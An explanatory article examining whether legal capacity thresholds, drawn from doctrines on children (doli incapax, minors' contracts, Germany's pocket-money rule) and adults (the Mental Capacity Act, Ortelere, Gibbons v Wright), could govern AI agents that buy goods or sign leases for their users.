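# Capacity thresholds for letting AI agents make binding decisions for people

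## What it means for an AI agent to bind a person

Capacity is the ability a person must have before the law gives their decision its usual effect. A ten-year-old can agree to buy a car, and a patient too confused to follow a surgeon's explanation can nod at a consent form, but neither agreement has that effect. A capacity threshold is the level of ability a decision-maker must demonstrate before a given kind of decision becomes binding. Lawyers developed these rules for people, but software now buys goods and signs documents for its users. This raises the question of whether a threshold of ability could also govern software, or whether other rules already govern it.

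An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks such as buying or booking without a person approving each step. The word "agent" here implies nothing about legal status. By late 2026 several AI agents could complete a purchase from search to payment. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders across the merchant network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, ranked Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT highest for the week of Black Friday. The sums are still tiny. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025.

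### From an instruction to a contract

Suppose a person tells an AI agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for up to $200. Later, the same person tells it to find a flat and sign a twelve-month lease for $24,000 in total rent.

According to the Australian law firm Thomsons, the software generally receives a goal, works out the steps, uses websites and other systems to carry them out, and adjusts as results come in. To buy the vacuum cleaner, it searches, compares some models and chooses one. Forter distinguishes two ways of checking out. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format through which the store hands its checkout to the software. Muse and Grok use the store's ordinary web pages as a shopper would, adding the item to the cart, filling in the forms and paying. In the week of Black Friday, four in five agent orders on Forter's network went through the ordinary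 pages. The agent pays with a card or wallet that the person has linked beforehand. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Wallet, new in November 2026, lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets. The lease would instead end with an application form and an electronic signature in the person's name.

Under ordinary contract law, that last click creates an obligation. A contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it, and courts judge acceptance by outward signs, not private intentions. When a human shops online, the outward sign is easy to find because the same person saw the page and pressed the button. When an AI agent shops, there are several possible signs. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, a commentary from the US law firm FBT Gibbons, lists the original instruction, a standing setting, a confirmation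 in the chat, the agent's click, a request from one computer system to another, and the authorisation of the payment. The agent may click weeks after the person gave the instruction. The person may not have known the seller, price or terms when giving it, and may never see the checkout page.

Patel expects judges to apply existing doctrine to these new facts, and does not think a special law of AI contracts is needed. On this view, the practical question is when a person's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to that person's assent to a particular set of terms, and it is not much use to ask whether an AI can form a contract.

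### The legal vocabulary

The following terms are used in common-law countries, such as England, Australia and the United States. The person who gives the instruction is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that a human or software agent acts for and may bind. The store and the landlord are counterparties, the people or businesses on the other side of the transaction. Buying the vacuum cleaner and signing the lease are both binding decisions because each changes the principal's legal position.

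A legal agent is a person whom the law of agency recognises as acting for another, the principal. Almost anyone may be an agent, but an agent needs authority, the power that the principal has given, or appears to have given, the agent to bind them. Authority is actual when the principal granted it, whether in words ("buy a vacuum cleaner for up to $200") or by implication (paying for delivery, if the store offers no other way to get it home). Authority is apparent when the principal's own words or conduct lead the counterparty reasonably to believe that the agent has it. For example, a company might give a clerk the title of purchasing manager and privately tell the clerk to spend no more than $5,000. The company may well have to honour an order for $8,000, since the supplier knew about the title and had no way of knowing about the limit. As Thomsons explains, internal limits on authority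 are irrelevant unless the principal has communicated them to third parties, and the principal bears the risk of miscommunication. An agent with neither kind of authority generally cannot bind the principal, although the principal may adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

Attribution is a rule that treats what a system did as the act of a particular person. It does not require a legal agent, so it suits software well. Statutes on electronic agents contain such rules, and private contracts can too. For example, Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, a notice from the US bank to its customers, states that the bank may treat a request that arrives through a third-party AI tool as if it came directly from the customer.

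A void contract never had any legal effect, so neither side owes the other anything under it. A lack of capacity often makes a contract voidable instead, which means it is valid until the protected party chooses to cancel it. If some failing in the AI agent made the lease void, the landlord could not claim the rent and the tenant would have no right to stay in the flat. If it made the lease voidable at the tenant's choice, the tenant could keep a good bargain or escape a bad one, and the landlord would not know whether the lease would last. So anyone who proposes a capacity threshold for AI agents needs to say what happens to the contract when an agent falls short of it. The contract might be void, voidable, or valid with a penalty for whoever put the agent to work.

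### Four questions that people often confuse

People arguing about AI agents tend to confuse four questions, though answering one rarely settles another. The questions are whether the software is a legal person, whether it has authority, whether it can decide well enough, and who bears the loss when it errs.

Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Adults, children and companies all have it. AI agents do not, as Thomsons states for Australia, so they cannot owe duties, enter into contracts or be sued in their own name. What they agree to can still have legal effect. A drinks machine has no legal personality either, yet a customer who puts a coin in it buys a drink from the company that runs it. But because AI agents lack personality, the software can never be the one who pays. Agency law also fits them awkwardly, because it assumes that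 the agent is a legal person. A court that wants to hold the principal to the deal has to extend agency by analogy or rely on attribution.

Authority concerns the link between the principal and the particular act. Patel separates it from identity, which concerns who acted. Proof that a linked account placed an order is not proof that its owner wanted that order. Once identity is clear, the dispute moves to whether the instruction covered this seller, price, substitute or bundle. "Buy a vacuum cleaner for up to $200" leaves open whether the limit includes delivery and whether a refurbished model is acceptable. If the agent used the store's ordinary pages, the store may not have known that software placed the order, let alone that it had a spending limit.

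An agent's ability is separate from its authority, because a principal can give complete authority to an agent that shops badly. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, and that many agents did not know which questions to ask, such as whether a television had to be suitable for gaming. More authority would not have helped them. Conversely, software that is excellent at choosing flats has no power to rent one for somebody who never asked it to.

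The word "capacity" needs care here for two reasons. First, capacity differs from good judgement on a particular occasion. Adults with full capacity often make foolish purchases, and courts hold them to the bargain. A figure like Visa's measures outcomes, and it is not obvious how many bad outcomes should count as a lack of ability. Second, capacity rules usually concern the person who will live with the decision. In the example, that person is a competent adult, and the doubt is about the software they chose. Much of the dispute is over whether the legal idea of capacity can be applied to the tool instead of the principal.

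A court can hold the contract binding without settling who bears the loss. The shopper may owe the store the full price and still have a right to return the goods, a refund from the bank, or a claim against the company that built the agent. Banks took different positions in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported Wells Fargo's change of terms in November. A month earlier, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Patel predicts that the loss will tend to fall on whichever party is least able to reconstruct what terms applied and why the principal should count as having agreed to them.

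### What could go wrong with the appliance and the flat

The agent could buy a vacuum cleaner with the wrong plug, or one that takes bags nobody sells any more. It could choose a $195 model and go over the limit once the store adds delivery. It could order twice because a page was slow to load, or pay a seller that does not exist. In Patel's example, which is perhaps more likely, a household agent buys an equivalent replacement for the product its user wanted, and the seller's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Most of the other mistakes cost around $200 and are discovered when the parcel arrives or fails to arrive. A subscription can run for months, and a limit on the price of one order does not stop it. Patel sees a possible argument for the shopper in such a case. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the user had a chance to read them, and that reasoning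 is weaker when the user never visited the page.

More things can go wrong with the lease, and the problems take longer to appear. The listing may be fraudulent, in which case the person loses the deposit. The agent may guess the person's income incorrectly on the application. It may sign for two flats because it mistook one landlord's silence for a refusal. It cannot smell whether a flat is damp. The lease may forbid pets, renew automatically, or give the tenant no way to leave early if their job moves to another city in the third month. Several of these errors don't breach the person's instructions, since the person asked for a signed lease at that rent and got one. A tenant who cannot end the lease early has to keep living in the flat and may owe most of the $24,000.

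An AI agent that is good enough to buy a vacuum cleaner may not be good enough to sign a lease. The rules on authority do not address this difference and would let the principal delegate both tasks.

### Three ways the law can gate a decision

A legal system can admit people to a decision by their status, admit them by demonstrated ability, or admit everyone and impose liability afterwards.

Age is the most common gate by status. A minimum voting age, for example, applies regardless of how well informed a person is. A licence also works as a status for anyone who checks it, although the holder normally had to pass a test to get it. Such gates are easy to apply and leave little to argue about, but they give the wrong result for many individuals. Citi has applied one to software. Albu reports that it bars all third-party AI agents from logging into customer accounts or carrying out transactions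 on its digital banking platforms, so an agent's record of good or bad decisions makes no difference.

Gates based on demonstrated ability include the driving test and a doctor's assessment of whether a patient understands a proposed operation. Such gates treat individuals more fairly, but somebody has to do the assessing, and the result is only as good as the test. One round of testing could cover every copy of a software system, which might make it far cheaper per decision than assessing people one at a time. But developers keep updating their systems, and Thomsons notes that many AI agents behave differently from one run to the next even when the inputs are similar, so a pass in March may be weak evidence of how an agent will handle a lease in June.

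The remaining option is to let anyone act and make somebody pay for any damage afterwards. Nobody needs permission to publish an article, for example, but a writer who libels someone can be sued. Wells Fargo's terms come close to this approach, because customers may connect an AI tool and are responsible for what it does, though the bank may block particular tools. Liability after the fact doesn't delay transactions, and it gives whoever would have to pay a reason to choose the agent carefully. It works badly when the injured party can't find anyone responsible, or when the responsible person has no money. Speed is also a problem, because an AI agent can make thousands of decisions in seconds, as Thomsons points out, and a mistake can spread widely before anyone brings a claim.

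Most regulated activities combine these methods. A driver must be old enough and have passed the test, and is still liable for a crash. The law on children also sets fixed ages for some purposes, and for others it depends on what the individual child understood.

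## Legal doctrine on children: criminal responsibility and contracts

Criminal law in some countries considers what a particular child understood, while contract law depends mostly on the child's age. In those countries, a 12-year-old who steals a phone is presumed not to understand enough to be guilty of theft, but evidence can overturn that presumption. A 12-year-old who buys the phone on credit can usually get out of the deal, however well they understood it, though there are exceptions for certain kinds of purchase.

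### How doli incapax works

Doli incapax, Latin for "incapable of crime", is the presumption that a young child cannot form criminal intent. The High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016) explains that, at common law, no child under seven could be guilty of an offence, whatever the evidence. From seven until the fourteenth birthday, the court presumed that the child lacked capacity unless the prosecution proved otherwise. From 14, the presumption no longer applied. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) has raised the lower age from seven to ten.

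For a child in the middle band, the prosecution must prove that the child did the act with whatever intent the offence requires. It must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the act was seriously wrong, not just naughty. In *R v JTB* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, traced the test back to an older idea that a guilty child must be able to "discern between good and evil". The stricter wording came later. In a 1918 trial, the judge told the jury that the boy must have known his act was "gravely wrong, seriously wrong".

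England no longer has the presumption. In 1992 Liverpool magistrates convicted a boy known as C of interfering with a motorcycle, intending to steal it or ride it away. They inferred from the facts of the offence that he knew it was seriously wrong, according to the law report in The Independent. A lower appeal court upheld the conviction and declared the presumption obsolete, but the House of Lords reversed that decision in 1995 and left abolition to Parliament. The judges in *C (A Minor) v Director of Public Prosecutions* observed that the presumption often prevented a charge from being brought at all, and that abolishing it could expose children to the full criminal process at a younger age than in most of Western Europe. A few days later a minister told Parliament that the government had thought in 1990 that the presumption made proper allowance for children's developing understanding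 (Hansard, 1995). Under a new government, Parliament abolished it in section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998.

For a while it was unclear whether Parliament had abolished only the presumption of incapacity, under which the prosecution loses if nobody produces any evidence about the child, or also the defence of incapacity, which the child has to raise. *Hello, Doli?* (Wortley, 2007) discusses a case in which judges suggested that the defence might have survived. *R v JTB*, which concerned a 12-year-old, settled that section 34 had removed both, as recorded in *R v JTB (on appeal from R v T)* (LCCSA, 2009), a case note from a London solicitors' association. England's only age threshold for criminal responsibility is now ten.

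### Proving what one child knew

Australia kept the presumption, and *RP v The Queen* shows how hard it can be to rebut. RP was about eleven and a half when he sexually assaulted his younger brother. He used force, covered his brother's mouth, stopped when an adult came home, and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge concluded that RP must have known this was seriously wrong. The High Court acquitted him. In its view, nobody could assume that a child of that age understands that hurting and distressing a younger sibling is seriously wrong. The prosecution had offered no evidence about RP's upbringing or his progress at school, and the only reports on his intelligence, which was very low, were from when he was 17 and 18.

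The High Court of Australia also said that answers in a police interview may be enough to show that a child knew an act was wrong, while in other cases the court will need evidence about school and home. Children more readily understand that an act is wrong when it involves something they know first-hand, so most understand theft sooner than forgery or fare evasion. The judges were wary of accepting less evidence as a child approaches 14, because children mature at different rates. They also required separate proof for each charge, even where the same child had done much the same thing a few weeks earlier.

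The judges quoted an old objection to the rule from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, that "the more warped the child's moral standards, the safer he is" from correction. They were not persuaded, because correction for this offence could include up to 25 years in prison and a place on an offenders' register.

The decision had a large effect. *Review of the operation of doli incapax in NSW* (Bellew and Loy, 2025), a report commissioned by the state government, cites state crime statistics on children aged 10 to 13 whom police took to court. The share of cases that ended with an offence proven fell from 76% in 2015–16 to 16% in 2022–23, while the share in which prosecutors withdrew every charge rose from 12% to 53%. The number of cases going to court hardly changed, so police were still charging children whom prosecutors could not expect to convict. Some of those children spent months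 on bail or in custody before their cases ended.

Lawyers for Aboriginal children told the review that the failed prosecutions show that most children of this age lack capacity. Bellew and Loy did not accept this, because in many cases the prosecution had offered no evidence on the point. Such evidence is hard to collect because police have to approach schools, carers and several government departments, families are reluctant to help, and expert reports are rare. If the party with the burden of proof cannot get the evidence, a rebuttable presumption works much like a higher age limit, and courts learn little about the individual child.

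The wording of the test may matter less than who applies it and how. Queensland and Western Australia both ask whether the child had the capacity to know that the act was wrong, which is slightly easier to prove than actual knowledge. Yet in 2022–23 Queensland convicted 82% of children covered by the test, while Western Australia convicted 43%.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Bellew and Loy recommended keeping the test from *RP*, writing it into statute with a list of relevant factors, and training police to consider capacity before they charge a child. Parliament largely agreed. The Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) sets out the new section 5, in force since 1 March 2026. The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong in a moral sense. A court must consider the conduct, the surrounding circumstances, the child's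 development and education, and the environment the child grew up in, so far as it knows about them. It may not infer knowledge merely because the child did the act.

One provision goes further than the review did by allowing a court to find the presumption rebutted on the conduct and its circumstances alone, "without or despite other evidence" of the child's intellectual and moral development. In the NSW Government press release *Minns Labor Government passes reforms strengthening responses to youth crime*, ministers said the Act both put the current test into law and made it easier for prosecutors to rebut the presumption. Both descriptions can be accurate in principle, but it is not clear that RP would be acquitted under the new section, because nearly all the prosecution's evidence against him was about the circumstances. The state's Attorney General must review the changes eighteen months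 after they began.

Other parts of Australia have changed the fixed minimum age instead. Victoria raised its minimum to 12 on 30 September 2025, and the state's Commission for Children and Young People's *Raising the age of criminal responsibility needs to go further* (2025) argues for 14. Under the Victorian legislation, before charging a child of 12 or 13, police must consider whether they have admissible evidence to rebut the presumption, and must record their reasons. The Australian Capital Territory has had a minimum age of 14 since July 2025, but ACT Policing's *Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility* lists exceptions for 12- and 13-year-olds accused of murder and a few other grave offences. Queensland is keeping its minimum at ten, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025* (2025).

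### Contracts that a child can escape

In contract cases, courts do not similarly examine what a child understood. In the United States, a contract made by someone under 18 is generally voidable. The minor, however shrewd, can cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and the adult on the other side is bound unless the minor does so. English law gives minors similar protection, but the rules depend on the type of contract. An ordinary purchase does not bind the minor unless they confirm it as an adult, whereas a lease binds them unless they repudiate it in time.

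Complete protection would hurt children who have to fend for themselves, since nobody would sell them food or clothes on credit. Courts therefore hold minors to contracts for necessaries, regardless of how capable the minor is of making the decision. Necessaries are things that suit the minor's way of life and that they need at the time. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a London tailor sued a Cambridge student who was still a minor for the price of clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because he had to prove that the student needed the clothes, and the student's father had already supplied him with plenty. Even when the goods are necessaries, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 obliges the minor to pay only a reasonable price, which may be less than the agreed price.

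The risk of contracting with a minor falls on the seller, generally even if the seller honestly believed the buyer was an adult. Sellers respond by asking a parent to sign or to guarantee the debt. Apparent authority instead puts the loss on the principal. So a capacity rule for AI agents modelled on the rules for minors would move risk from the person who chose the software to the store that sold to it. Stores would probably ask for an adult's confirmation, as sellers have long done with teenagers, and that would remove much of the point of using an agent.

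### Limited capacity in the German Civil Code

German law has a middle category between children who cannot contract and adults who can. Under sections 104 and 105 of the Civil Code, a child under seven has no capacity to contract, and anything they agree to is void. The same rule applies to adults with a lasting mental disorder that prevents them from deciding freely. Section 106 gives minors aged seven or over limited capacity, which the following sections define.

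Under section 107, the minor needs a parent's prior consent to anything that is not purely to the minor's legal advantage. The test is legal, not economic, so nobody has to judge whether the deal is a good one. A ten-year-old can accept a bicycle as a gift but cannot buy a €1,000 bicycle for €100 without consent, because the purchase creates a duty to pay.

Under section 108, a contract that a minor makes without the necessary consent takes effect only if the parents approve it. The seller can ask them to decide, and if they don't answer within two weeks, the law treats their silence as a refusal. Section 109 lets the seller withdraw before the parents approve, though generally not if the seller knew that the buyer was a minor. Under section 111, a one-sided act, such as giving notice to end a lease, is void from the start if the minor lacked consent.

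Two further provisions give a minor full capacity within a particular field. Under section 112, parents may authorise a minor to run a business with the family court's approval, and the minor can then act as an adult in transactions which that business involves. Section 113 sets a similar rule for employment. For example, a 17-year-old with a court-approved bicycle repair shop can order spare parts alone but still needs consent to buy a motorbike for personal use.

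### Pocket money and prepaid budgets

Section 110, the "pocket-money paragraph", is the rule most obviously relevant to software. A contract that a minor makes without specific consent is valid from the start if the minor pays with money that the parents provided for that purpose or for the minor to spend freely. Money from someone else, such as a grandparent, also counts if the parents agreed to the gift.

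Under section 110, a purchase is valid only once the minor has paid in full, so a purchase paid for in instalments from future pocket money becomes valid only with the last instalment. The money must also be spent on what the parents gave it for. If they give a child €30 for a schoolbook and the child buys a video game, section 110 does not cover the game. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, dealt with a minor who had bought a lottery ticket with pocket money, won 4,000 marks and spent most of it on a car. Section 110 covered the ticket but not the car, because parents who let a child buy a lottery ticket have not agreed to the purchase of a car.

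A prepaid budget for an AI agent looks much the same. A person loads $200 onto a card, the agent spends it, and nobody has to assess how well the agent shops, because the loss cannot exceed $200. But most payment limits control only what leaves the account, not what the person has promised. An agent with a $2,000 limit could pay the deposit on the flat and commit its user to $24,000 in rent.

Section 110 avoids this by making the contract's validity depend on full payment. If a legislature applied the same rule to software, the user would be bound by the vacuum cleaner purchase once the agent had paid for it, but would not be bound by the lease for the full year. For a subscription paid monthly, German lawyers would generally treat the contract as valid for the months already paid for but not the rest, which would deal with Patel's example of the household purchase that becomes a recurring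 charge. As in the lottery case, an agent that sold something or received a large refund would not automatically have its user's permission to spend the proceeds. A wallet that refilled automatically from a bank account would defeat the purpose of the rule.

The comparison fails on who bears the loss from a mistake. If a child spends schoolbook money on a game, the shop has to take the game back, but if an AI agent spends its vacuum-cleaner budget on a drone, existing attribution rules may well let the shop hold the user to the purchase. The German rule validates certain contracts that would otherwise fail, whereas a software budget limits a power the user has already delegated. To reproduce the rule's protection as well as its spending cap, a legislature would have to make purchases outside the budget's purpose ineffective, and would probably have to let the shop see that purpose.

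### Presumption and rebuttal as a design for software

No published work appears to apply doli incapax to AI agents in any detail, so the discussion below only tentatively considers how far the doctrine's structure could apply to them.

The content of the doli incapax test does not transfer to AI agents that make binding decisions. Doli incapax concerns blame, so a prosecutor has to prove that a child understood that an act was morally wrong. An AI agent can sign a ruinous lease without anyone having done anything wrong. The presumption also protects the child whose ability is in doubt, whereas a capacity rule for software would protect its user. Software's own lack of contractual capacity would not necessarily prevent it from acting for a user, since common-law courts allow minors to act as agents for adults. Seriousness would also affect the two thresholds in opposite ways. The Australian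 Capital Territory sets a lower age of criminal responsibility for murder than for theft, whereas anyone designing a threshold for binding decisions would presumably demand more ability for signing a lease than for buying a vacuum cleaner.

The structure of the doctrine is a more promising model for AI agents. A regulator could bar agents from some decisions, presume them unable to make others until proven otherwise, and allow small purchases without restriction. The point about theft and forgery in *RP* suggests that the proof should concern the specific kind of decision, so a good record of buying appliances would count for little in decisions about leases. Just as a court may not infer a child's understanding merely from the act, one successful purchase would be weak evidence of an agent's ability.

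The rules on children rely on age, and software has no equivalent. Age is easy to check and only increases. An AI agent may get worse at a task after an update, and its release date or price is weak evidence of how well it reads a lease. A fixed line for software would have to rest on the type or value of the transaction, as the pocket-money rule partly does, or on a test result that somebody keeps up to date.

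The burden of proof should probably rest on the developer. New South Wales shows the problem with placing it on people who cannot get the evidence, and a shopper or a landlord would be even less able to get it than the police. A developer can run the same agent through thousands of trial leases and keep the records. However, the criminal standard of proof seems too strict. Hamer and Crofts (2023) defend that standard in *The Logic and Value of the Presumption of Doli Incapax* because wrongly convicting a child who lacks capacity does far more harm than wrongly acquitting one who has it. The harms from mistakes about a lease are more evenly balanced, because a tenant wrongly held to it and a landlord wrongly deprived of it both lose money.

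Proof would also have to come earlier than it does in criminal cases. The High Court decided RP's case more than two years after his trial, and one of the judges noted a gap of about seven years in the evidence about his development. A store needs to know at the checkout whether the sale will stand. If developers had to rebut the presumption before their agents could act, the scheme would in practice be a licensing system, and anyone who wanted a licence would have an incentive to produce the evidence.

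The German suspended contract offers a way to handle a decision made without capacity. Criminal law does not, since an acquittal leaves no bargain to enforce or cancel. If an unproven agent signed a one-year lease, the landlord could ask the tenant to confirm it and would know within two weeks whether the flat was let. That would be slow for the purchase of a vacuum cleaner, but it is a short wait for a year's commitment, and a court would not have to decide how well the software had understood what it signed.

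## Legal doctrine on adults: mental capacity and competence to contract

The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, so their ability becomes an issue only when someone disputes it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs disputes about care, medical treatment and money when someone else may have to decide for the person. Older judge-made rules determine whether a contract or gift the person has already made stands. Both sets of rules concern the ability to make a particular decision, so they resemble a threshold for AI agents more closely than most rules on children do.

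### The Mental Capacity Act test

Under section 1 of the Act, everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Whoever disputes this must prove that incapacity is more likely than not and that all practicable steps to help the person decide have failed. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity, so a pensioner who understands a terrible investment is free to make it.

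Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person must be able to understand the information relevant to a decision, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision by any means. Lacking any one of these abilities is enough for incapacity. Some are fairly easy to satisfy, since the information can be explained in simple language or pictures and the person may forget it soon afterwards. Using or weighing information can be harder than understanding it. A patient with anorexia may explain the dangers of starvation accurately but be unable to let them affect a decision about eating.

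Under section 2, the inability must also result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. A tenant who can't follow a lease because it is in a language they don't know does not lack capacity under the Act.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a functional test, which assesses what the person can do. The UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) contrasts it with two alternatives law reformers considered before the Act. A status test is based on age or diagnosis. An outcome test is based on the content of the decision, so anyone who rejects conventional wisdom fails. Visa's trial of 22 shopping agents was an outcome test in this sense, because it counted suitable purchases.

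The objection to outcome tests is that assessors can impose their own values on the person. Software has no recognised right to its own tastes, but the objection still applies to tests of AI agents because assessors could override the user's preferences. A fair test would compare each purchase with what the user asked for, however odd, rather than with what the assessor would have bought.

### Fixing what the person has to understand

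Anyone applying the four abilities must first decide which information is relevant, and *JB* shows how judges do this. JB, a 38-year-old autistic man, wanted a sexual relationship. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and infection, and his own right to refuse. He did not understand that a partner must consent throughout, and he told a psychologist that a woman who had said yes could not change her mind.

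The trial judge treated the decision as whether to consent to sex, so the partner's consent was not relevant information and JB had capacity. The Court of Appeal treated the decision as whether to engage in sex, which made the partner's consent essential, and the UK Supreme Court agreed. It sent the case back for a final ruling because the first hearing had not fully examined the point, but on the available evidence JB could not make the decision.

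The judges first define the decision in light of the facts. They then identify the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences, for the person and for others, of deciding either way or of not deciding. Finally, they ask whether the person can understand and use that information and, if not, whether an impairment is the cause. The relevant information varies from case to case. For example, pregnancy is irrelevant to a same-sex relationship, while a particular partner's convictions for serious sexual offences may matter a great deal. A court must not expect a disabled person to foresee more consequences, or analyse them more finely, than other adults do.

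The court must also assess capacity for the decision the person actually faces, even if somebody has simplified it for them. In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), a woman with a severe head injury had settled her claim against a motorcyclist for £12,500. Her later advisers valued the claim at over £2 million, and the motorcyclist's side valued it at about £800,000. A judge had found no proof that she was unable to settle the small claim her first lawyers had drafted, but both sides accepted that she could not have conducted the full claim. The UK Supreme Court assessed her capacity against the full claim, because otherwise she would have been treated as having capacity only because her lawyers had advised her badly.

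The same steps would work for the lease. The relevant information would include the total rent, the ways to end the lease early, and how a false income figure would affect the landlord. If an agent reduced the decision to finding a flat for under $2,000 a month, it might pass a test on that question but miss what makes a lease difficult. So whoever sets the threshold should define the decision rather than rely on the agent's summary of it.

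The upper limit from *JB* should probably not apply to software. Few tenants read every clause, and it would be unfair to demand this only of disabled tenants. That reason for leniency doesn't extend to software that can read the whole lease in seconds.

### Understanding a contract without being able to refuse it

In *Kicks & Anor v Leigh*, a dispute over an elderly woman's gift to her daughter, an English judge explained that the Mental Capacity Act's test applies directly only to matters for the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity. Courts still use judge-made tests for other matters, including whether a contract or gift is valid.

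Many U.S. states follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law by a private body of lawyers and judges. Section 15 makes a contract voidable if a party has a mental illness or defect and meets either of two tests, which Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Capacity to Contract* (2008), a post on a law firm's blog, calls cognitive and volitional. The cognitive test, which a Massachusetts court quoted in *Krasner v. Berk*, covers a person who cannot understand the transaction's nature and consequences in a reasonable manner. The volitional test covers a person who may fully understand the transaction but cannot act reasonably in relation to it, and it applies only if the other party has reason to know of the condition.

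In *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), the New York Court of Appeals relied on a draft of the volitional test. Grace Ortelere, a 60-year-old teacher, was on leave after a breakdown, and her psychiatrist had diagnosed a psychotic form of depression. In February 1965 she retired and chose the largest available pension, $450 a month, which would stop when she died. Under her earlier choice she would have received $375 a month, and her husband, who had given up his job to care for her, would have received whatever was left in her pension reserve when she died. She died less than two months after retiring, and he got none of the $62,165 in the reserve.

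Three days before she applied, Mrs Ortelere had sent the pension board a letter asking eight precise questions about her options. The majority accepted that she understood her choice but held that psychosis could have made her incapable of choosing voluntarily. It also reasoned that the board knew or should have known about her illness, and that undoing the choice would cost it little. The court ordered a new trial. The dissenting judge thought the letter showed "a mind fully in command" and that the choice made sense, because a couple with no other income needed the extra $75 a month and nothing suggested that she expected to die soon.

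The dissent's objection is reasonable, because the majority relied partly on how foolish the choice looked, which comes close to an outcome test. The majority tried to limit this risk by requiring a medically classified psychosis, since otherwise few contracts would be safe from challenge on psychological grounds.

The case is a reason not to rely on questions and answers when testing AI agents. Mrs Ortelere would have passed a written exam on pension options. An AI agent may likewise explain correctly why a lease is unsuitable and then sign it, which a tester would discover only by letting it act.

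### What the other side knew

English law gives more protection to the other party. If an adult lacked capacity when making a contract, the contract is valid unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, of the incapacity, in which case it is voidable. This is the rule in *Imperial Loan v Stone* (1892). It fits the way contract law judges agreement by outward signs.

*Hart v O'Connor* (1985) shows how harsh the rule can be. An elderly New Zealander with dementia agreed to sell land to a buyer who did not realise he was ill, and the seller's family later tried to undo the sale as unfair. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, refused. It held that a contract made by someone who seems to be of sound mind must meet the same standards as anyone else's, so the sale could be undone for unfairness only if there had been conduct that would also have released a person of sound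 mind. The textbook chapter *Capacity* (Oxford University Press, 2022) notes that the decision is controversial because the person with the impairment has to prove what the other side knew.

The American cognitive test does not require proof that the other party knew of the incapacity. But if the other party did not know and the terms were fair, the right to cancel ends to the extent that performance or changed circumstances would make cancelling unjust.

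Stores often cannot tell that software placed an order, so if English judges applied the knowledge rule to an AI agent's lack of ability, most losses would stay with the user, unlike under the rules on minors. The rule would have more effect if counterparties could check an agent's ability. For example, if a regulator published a list of agents that had failed a test on leases, a landlord who dealt with one of them could hardly deny having been warned. A United Nations model law on automated contracts offers countries a comparable rule for unexpected actions by software.

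*Dunhill* involved an exception to the knowledge rule. The motorcyclist had no reason to suspect that the claimant lacked capacity, but the settlement was still invalid because court rules require a judge to approve any settlement by a person who cannot conduct their own case. The UK Supreme Court said that such people need protection from their legal advisers as well as from themselves. Legislators could similarly require a human to approve a few kinds of high-stakes contracts made by AI agents, regardless of what the counterparty knew.

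### Capacity relative to the transaction

Judges also require different levels of understanding for different transactions. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Gibbons v Wright* (1954). Two elderly sisters owned land jointly with their brother's widow, on terms that gave the last survivor everything. The sisters signed documents that split the ownership into separate thirds, so each could leave her share by will. After both sisters had died, the widow claimed all the land, arguing that they had been incapable of understanding the documents, and a jury agreed on that point.

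The judges held that the law has no fixed standard of sanity for all transactions. Each party must be able to understand the general nature of the particular transaction when someone explains it. The sisters did not need to follow the legal wording, but they had to be able to understand that the last survivor would no longer take everything. The widow still lost because the documents were at most voidable, so only the sisters or their representatives could cancel them, and the sisters' executor wanted to keep them.

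English courts use the same test for contracts, according to the law firm Griffin Law. A person who needs help to understand a deal must have enough insight to realise that they need advice, and must be able to find a suitable adviser and decide based on the advice.

*Gibbons* treats powers of attorney more strictly. A power of attorney is void if the person signing it is incapable of understanding the authority it gives. This matters for AI agents because their users may lack capacity. Suppose a man with advanced dementia links a shopping agent to his bank card, and a store that knows nothing of his condition fills the order. If he had bought the goods himself, the knowledge rule would protect the store. In *Dunhill*, the claimant's lawyers argued that this protection does not apply when an agent makes the contract, because a principal without capacity cannot give anyone authority. The Supreme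 Court found the earlier cases confused and declined to decide the point, so the position is unclear even for human agents.

Larger gifts require more understanding. *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* quotes the main authority, *Re Beaney* (1978), in which the judge said that a low degree of understanding is enough for a gift that is trivial relative to the donor's assets. Someone who gives away their only valuable asset needs as much understanding as a person making a will. They must understand how much they are giving away and what claims others might have to it. In *MacDougall v Thomas* (2026), a family dispute over gifts of property, the judge called this test "a sliding scale depending on the circumstances".

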